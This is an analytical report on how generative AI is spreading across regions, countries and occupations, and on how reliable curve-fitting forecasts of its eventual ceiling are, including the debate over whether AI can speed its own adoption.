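Microsoft describes a widening divide, and the gap did grow from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points in about a year. But a growing gap is normal in the early years of diffusion, even when one region is simply following the same path as another a few years later. For example, if two regions follow the same logistic curve with a slope of 0.4 per year and one is three years behind, the follower is at 7% when the leader is at 20%, a gap of 13 points. The gap grows to 27 points when the leader reaches 50%, then shrinks to 17 by the time the leader reaches 90%.

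The ratio between the regions is more informative, because on a shared curve it falls from the start. In this example it falls from 2.9 to 2.2 and then to 1.2. In Microsoft's data it has stayed at about 1.8, which suggests that adoption in the South is slightly slower as well as later. But if the South had moved along the same curve as the North since early 2025, with a ceiling of 100%, it would have reached 17.0% rather than 16.2%, and errors in the estimates could easily account for a difference that small.

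If usage in the South kept growing at its recent pace of about three points a year, it would reach the North's early-2025 level in 2028, a lag of roughly three years.

The averages also hide fast growth in parts of Asia. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using generative AI rose by 36% in Thailand and 31% in Laos, compared with 20% in the Global North. But a high growth rate adds few users when the starting share is low. Thailand's share rose by 3.3 percentage points, from about 9% to 12.4%, while the North's rose by 4.6 points.

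### AI-written code in six countries

Programmers leave a record of their work, so researchers can measure their AI use without asking them or relying on an AI company's data. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions, which are self-contained blocks of code. Their examples of human code came mainly from 2018, before capable AI models existed. To get AI versions that did the same job, they had one language model describe each function in English and another write new code from the description. Given two functions it had not seen before, one written by a human and one by AI, the classifier would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI's work about 96% of the time.

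The researchers applied it to 31 million functions that programmers had uploaded to GitHub, a website for sharing code, between 2019 and 2024. They included all the American contributors they could identify and samples of 2,000 programmers per quarter in five other countries.

| Country | AI-written share of Python functions, December 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% |
| Germany | 24.3% |
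| France | 23.2% |
| India | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.4% |
| China | 11.7% |

The United States led throughout. India started late but caught up rapidly from 2023, and by the end of 2024 it was close to France and Germany. Russia and China rose more slowly, and China remained far behind the United States.

India is much poorer than China or Russia, so income can't explain this order. A plausible cause is that American companies refuse to serve China and Russia. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that regulation or sanctions may be responsible, but they also cite evidence that sanctions do little to stop individuals from using language models. The figure for China may be misleading, because many Chinese programmers use a rival site, Gitee, which the study doesn't cover.

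Programmers who share Python code are also atypical of their countries. They have computers, internet access and technical skills, so the study shows how far adoption can converge once people have those things. India's share was 72% of the American one, a much smaller gap than in its score for Claude use across the whole population. Part of India's rise could reflect a high proportion of newcomers to GitHub, who in the United States used AI for 41% of their functions, compared with 28% for the most experienced users. The data also stop in December 2024, before coding agents became common, and include no low-income country.

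### What holds poorer countries back

Microsoft attributes the gap between North and South to electricity, internet access and digital skills. It shows that all three are scarcer in the South but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. A rough calculation is possible for the first two:

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Access to electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
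| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Used generative AI, first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

In the South, there were about 23 AI users for every 100 people online (15.4 / 65.7). If internet access rose to the North's level and this ratio stayed the same, the share using AI would be

0.901 × 15.4 / 0.657 ≈ 21.1%

That would close 5.7 points of the 12.1-point gap, or a little under half. The same calculation for electricity closes only 1.6 points, although it ignores power cuts. The two effects overlap because people need power to get online. The effects of connectivity and skills also overlap, because people learn digital skills mostly by being online.

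The calculation probably overstates the effect of internet access. People who are offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those online, so a smaller share of them would use AI if they were connected. Microsoft's method also adjusts its estimates for internet access, which builds some of the relationship between access and AI use into the data.

The quality of connections differs too. WIPO reports that only 12% of Africans had access to 5G networks in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans, and that damage to undersea cables disrupts the internet more in sub-Saharan Africa than in other regions. A broken cable can cut users off from a chatbot that runs in a data centre on another continent. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak management and institutions as constraints, and recommends adapting cheap, specialised AI to local languages and needs.

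Language has the best statistical support as a separate cause of low adoption. Microsoft's first report found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, had lower adoption even after adjustment for GDP and internet access. Schooling could still explain part of that difference.

South Korea and Japan offer evidence from changes over time. On a standard knowledge test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered about 70% of questions correctly in English but only 50% in Japanese. With the later GPT-4o, the gap was nine points. On a harder test, GPT-5, released in August 2025, did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of people using generative AI rose from about 17% to 24.7% in Japan and from about 26% to 40.6% in South Korea. In South Korea, use surged after GPT-5's release.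 In both countries, use grew about twice as fast as the world average.

Better language support probably helped, but new national policies were taking effect in Japan at the same time, and both countries are rich and well connected. Speakers of smaller languages may have to wait longer for similar improvements. The multilingual test that Microsoft uses to track progress covers 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Lao or Chichewa, the main language of Malawi.

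### Closer to phones than to phone networks

Fink and colleagues estimated that developing economies had caught up in mobile network coverage but not in their use of phones and the internet. Generative AI looks similar so far. It quickly became available almost anywhere with a connection, but people in the Global South are only 56% as likely to use it as people in the North.

However, the 56% is not adjusted for income, so it is not directly comparable with Fink and colleagues' figures, which are. Since use of generative AI rises strongly with income, a similar adjustment would probably raise the 56%, perhaps by a lot. WIPO found that gaps in use have begun to narrow, but its estimates of intensity stop at 4G, so they don't cover generative AI.

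Counting users may also understate the inequality. In Microsoft's first report, 58.6% of working-age people in Singapore used AI, compared with less than 10% in some of the least developed countries, a ratio of about six to one or more. Singapore had 23 times as many Claude conversations per person as Nigeria. The two sources cover different services and countries, but the contrast suggests that people in poorer countries are less likely to use generative AI, and that those who use it do so less.

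## Will generative AI follow the older adoption curves?

The share of American adults who use generative AI could level off at about two thirds, or it could keep rising until nearly everyone uses it. Survey results up to August 2026 aren't enough to tell which will happen. The products are changing from chatbots that answer questions to agents that carry out whole tasks, which may affect how many people eventually use them. Researchers also disagree about whether the work of absorbing AI will take firms decades, as it did with electric power, or whether capable AI will do much of that work for them.

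### Why part of a curve is a poor guide

Dividing the logistic growth equation by P gives growth as a proportion of the share already reached:

(dP/dt) / P = b × (1 − P/K)

On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate falls in a straight line as adoption, P, rises, from b at the start to zero at the ceiling, K. Early data cover only the beginning of that line, so a forecaster has to extend it a long way to estimate the ceiling, and a small error in the slope can produce a large error in the estimate.

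Bick and colleagues found that 44.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024 and 54.5% in August 2025. For any ceiling above 54.5%, some logistic curve passes exactly through both figures. If the ceiling is 100%, the curve has a slope of

ln(0.545 / 0.455) − ln(0.446 / 0.554) ≈ 0.40

If the ceiling is 70%, the slope is 0.69. The two curves stay close together for about a year and then separate:

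| Date | Ceiling of 70% | Ceiling of 100% | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 59.9% | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| August 2026 | 61.3% | 64.1% | 60.8% |
| December 2029 | 69% | 87% | – |

The May result matched the higher ceiling almost exactly. The August result, from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, was below both curves. A logistic curve through the three August figures has a ceiling of 68%, so adding one more wave of the survey lowered the best estimate of the ceiling by about a third.

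That estimate is no more reliable than the previous one. With about 5,000 respondents in each wave, chance alone can easily move a result by a percentage point. If the August 2025 figure had been one point lower and the August 2026 figure one point higher, the implied ceiling would have been 91%.

The tracker's figure for use at work fell much further, from 45.2% of workers in May to 40.5% in August. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But Gallup found that daily use at work rose between February and August, so a change in how the survey measures use is at least as plausible as a real decline. More waves of the survey are needed to tell which explanation is right.

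### The bias in early estimates

Marketing researchers have long had this problem with the Bass model, which attributes new adoptions to outside influence (p) and the influence of earlier adopters (q). Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noticed that the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters in the last period of data, whenever that was. Researchers who stopped collecting data early therefore tended to conclude that the product had nearly finished spreading.

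The model was re-estimated for twelve innovations, with later observations added step by step. On average, each 10% increase in the observed number of adopters went with a 5% increase in the estimated ceiling, a 10% decrease in q and a 15% increase in p.

In data on real products, growing markets or falling prices might cause this drift. To rule that out, Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated data from the Bass model itself, with random noise added, and found drift of about the same size. The drift occurred because a short, noisy series contains too little information to estimate three parameters accurately at once. A lower ceiling with a higher q fits the early data nearly as well as the true combination. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimates of the ceiling and p could be 20% too low and the estimate of q 30% too high.

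Suppose that a product has a true ceiling of 80% of households, with the typical values of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. Errors of that size would give a ceiling of 64%, a p of 0.024 and a q of 0.49, which exaggerates how much buyers influence one another. The forecaster would expect the product to reach 95% of the lower ceiling after 11.6 years, but it would really take 13.6 years to reach 95% of the true one.

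More elaborate models didn't help. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added free parameters to the model, its estimates for six innovations drifted more, because more parameters had to be estimated from the same data.

The estimated ceiling of 68% for generative AI fits this pattern, since it is only seven points above the latest observation. If it were 20% too low, the true ceiling would be 85%. But a forecaster can't add a fixed correction to every early estimate. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the Bass estimates can drift in the opposite direction, depending on whether the true curve is skewed towards early or late adopters. The skew is hard to determine from only part of the curve.

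### A ceiling that moves

All these calculations assume a fixed ceiling on adoption, but ceilings often changed in the past. Tractors, for example, spread widely only after manufacturers made them versatile enough for most farm jobs. Rising ceilings were the most common reason that logistic curves failed to fit national totals for older technologies.

Generative AI has changed faster than tractors did. Someone with no use for a chatbot may want an agent that can write and test a program. If each product has its own S-curve, a graph of total use will show several curves, one after another. Suppose chatbots level off at 65% of adults, and agents later attract another 20% who never wanted a chatbot. A forecaster who fits a single curve during the pause between them will predict that use will level off at 65%, but it will later reach 85%.

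Measured adoption can also level off at a lower share as AI is built into search engines, phones and office software, because people who use it there may not count themselves as users.

The number of people who use generative AI and how often they use it may also have different ceilings. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and the survey company Ipsos. The share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, while the share using generative AI at all hardly changed between May and August. Counting only users would have shown a plateau while regular use was growing quickly.

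These two polls are no better a basis for a forecast than the two survey waves were. A logistic curve drawn through them, with a ceiling of 100%, would put the share of adults using AI nearly every day at 72% by August 2027, which is higher than the share who now use it at all.

Workers may also be using generative AI somewhat more intensively. The tracker reports that they spent 5.3% of their working hours using it in August 2026 and that it saved them 2.1% of their working time, compared with the same researchers' estimate of 1.4% in late 2024. These shares are still so low that the data give almost no indication of where they will level off.

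### Curves fitted to language models

Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, compared language models with mobile phones, personal computers, fixed broadband and electric vehicles. They fitted each with a Gompertz curve, an S-curve that rises early and then slows gradually:

L = A × e^(−B × e^(−Ct))

In the fitted curve, A is the ceiling, B sets how late the rise comes and C sets how steep it is. Adoption grows fastest when it reaches 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% in a logistic curve. Language models had the lowest B (0.927) and the highest C (1.31) of the five technologies. Occhini and colleagues conclude that language models skipped the slow start of a classic S-curve and went straight to "hyper-growth".

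However, for 2020 to 2024 they added up the speakers of every language covered by at least one openly available conversational model, instead of counting users. As soon as one such model covers Bengali, all Bengali speakers count, even if none of them ever uses it. People who speak two covered languages count twice. The curve therefore shows how quickly companies added languages. It resembles the figures for mobile network coverage, which also far exceeded use.

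The comparison of speeds is also hard to interpret, because Occhini and colleagues measure time in standard deviations of each technology's own series. One standard deviation is about 1.4 years for a series of five yearly observations and about 8.7 years for a series of thirty, so two technologies with the same C could differ sixfold in how fast they spread in calendar time. The fitted curve does have a slow start, since its parameters put coverage at 3% of the ceiling one standard deviation before the middle of the period and at 78% one standard deviation after it.

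*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models demand for technologies with a ceiling that can move. An AI winter is a collapse in funding for AI and interest in it, like that of the 1980s. Demand for each technology grows logistically, but its ceiling rises while related technologies are, taken together, more developed than it is. Better chips, for instance, might raise the ceiling for language models. Roman and Bertolotti simulated ten technologies, each linked to five others on average. When growth was fast but the links were weak, the technologies stagnated sooner and at a lower level than when growth was slow and the links were strong.

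The model can become unstable when Roman and Bertolotti add supply and investment. Investment increases supply, supply uses up demand, and sales attract more investment. The market settles down if sales attract investment slowly, but swings between boom and bust if they attract it faster than a critical rate. In their formula for a single technology, this critical rate is inversely proportional to the ceiling, so doubling the ceiling halves it. A rising ceiling can therefore destabilise a market even if investors behave as before. When the ten technologies were strongly linked, the swings became chaotic and demand eventually collapsed to zero.

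Roman and Bertolotti's model shows what could happen, but they don't estimate how likely it is. They chose the parameters to illustrate typical behaviour rather than to match the AI industry. They compared the model's booms and busts with real data only by eye, and that data came from trading in non-fungible tokens, a type of digital collectible. The model also assumes that a sale uses up demand as a meal satisfies hunger, which suits a collectible better than a tool that people use every day.

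A crash in investment doesn't necessarily reduce the number of users. The share of Americans using the internet rose from about 20% in 1997 to 60% in 2002, despite the dot-com crash. An AI winter might hurt adoption more if companies stopped offering free chatbots, which are much of the reason generative AI spread so quickly at first.

### Can AI remove the obstacles to its own spread?

Curve fitting can't show whether generative AI will face delays like those that slowed electric motors and automatic telephone exchanges. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that it will. They count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption and diffusion of those products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. A better model directly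 speeds up only the first stage. They therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades, though they call this a median outcome and don't give it a probability.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of adoption will depend more on human and organisational change. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years.

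If a hypothetical drug takes three years to discover and seven to test, and AI cuts discovery to three months, the total falls from 10 years to 7.25. After that, even a perfect AI could save only another three months on discovery. But Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether testing could change, with computer simulations replacing some of it and regulators working differently. They claim that institutions set the pace, which leaves open how fast institutions can change.

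*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, sets out the opposing case, drawing on work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tom Davidson. The argument concerns systems much more capable than today's. Such a system might adapt itself to an organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up its own deployment, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Davidson adds that even partial automation of mental work could speed up the rest. If so, earlier technologies would be a poor guide, because none of them could help with its own introduction.

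The case is strongest if AI can take over tasks without anyone redesigning the jobs around them. Feigenbaum and Gross's model of the telephone exchange helps to show why. In the earlier example, automating only one of an activity's two tasks raised its cost from 0.85 to 0.90, because the tasks no longer used the same method. If an AI can do that task the way a person did, reading the same emails and filling in the same forms, the firm keeps the benefit of a common method and the cost falls to 0.75 instead. The firm then gains at each step, so it doesn't have to automate both tasks at once. It would still have to automate both to bring the cost down to 0.65.

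Competition is a further argument for rapid diffusion, since firms and countries that delay may lose ground to those that don't. If AI spreads only because firms built around it outgrow the others, raising their share of an industry's output from 10% to 90% in five years requires a logistic slope of 0.88 per year. Their output would have to grow by about 140% a year while everyone else's stayed constant, and growth like that is rare across a whole industry. AI could spread much faster if established firms adopted it for fear of losing ground, but those firms would then face the usual problems of reorganisation, unless AI could solve them.

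Those who expect slow diffusion reply, as Sarma and colleagues summarise, that regulators must still approve new uses, courts must decide who is liable for mistakes, and companies must build robots and factories before AI can do much physical work. An AI can't grant regulatory approval, even if it might prepare an excellent application. Workers and voters may also resist, and a more capable system could provoke more resistance.

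These replies are convincing for medicine, construction and government, but weaker for work done entirely on a computer in firms that are free to organise it as they like. The speed of adoption may therefore differ widely between industries, with generative AI spreading much faster in software than in hospitals.

Much also depends on whether AI can do integration work, which is open-ended and so harder to check than code that can be run against tests. A firm may need months to discover whether a reorganised claims department works better. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The tests covered only one kind of work and the models of the time, and the researchers plan to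 repeat them with newer models. If the gap closes, the argument that AI can manage its own introduction becomes much stronger.

### What would count as evidence?

Low productivity gains so far don't decide the matter. They are what we would expect if diffusion is slow, but also if firms are in the early part of a productivity J-curve, and those who expect rapid diffusion are mostly talking about systems that don't exist yet. For that last reason, Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence will resolve the dispute gradually. Still, the two views imply different trends, and researchers could track several of them now:

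| What to measure | If organisations set the pace | If AI removes its own obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a new AI ability to its routine use in firms | Similar for each generation of models | Shorter with each generation |
| Spending on training and reorganisation for each dollar spent on AI | Stays high | Falls |
| Gains in established firms compared with new ones | New firms pull well ahead | Established firms gain almost as quickly |
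| Tasks for which at least half of workers use AI | Increase slowly, mostly in a few occupations | Increase quickly across many occupations |

Bick and colleagues already provide a baseline for the last of these. They report that in more than 80% of occupations, and for more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of workers use AI. In only 40% of occupations, and for less than 3% of tasks, do at least half of workers use it. If that share of tasks rose from 3% to 30% within two or three years, the change would be hard to reconcile with a process that takes decades. But this measure would miss tasks that agents do without any worker, so researchers would also need to count the work that agents complete.

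Direct measures of output are preferable where they are available, because users are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Coding agents have since improved so much that the measured slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason for caution about self-reported figures, such as the 2.1% of working time saved.
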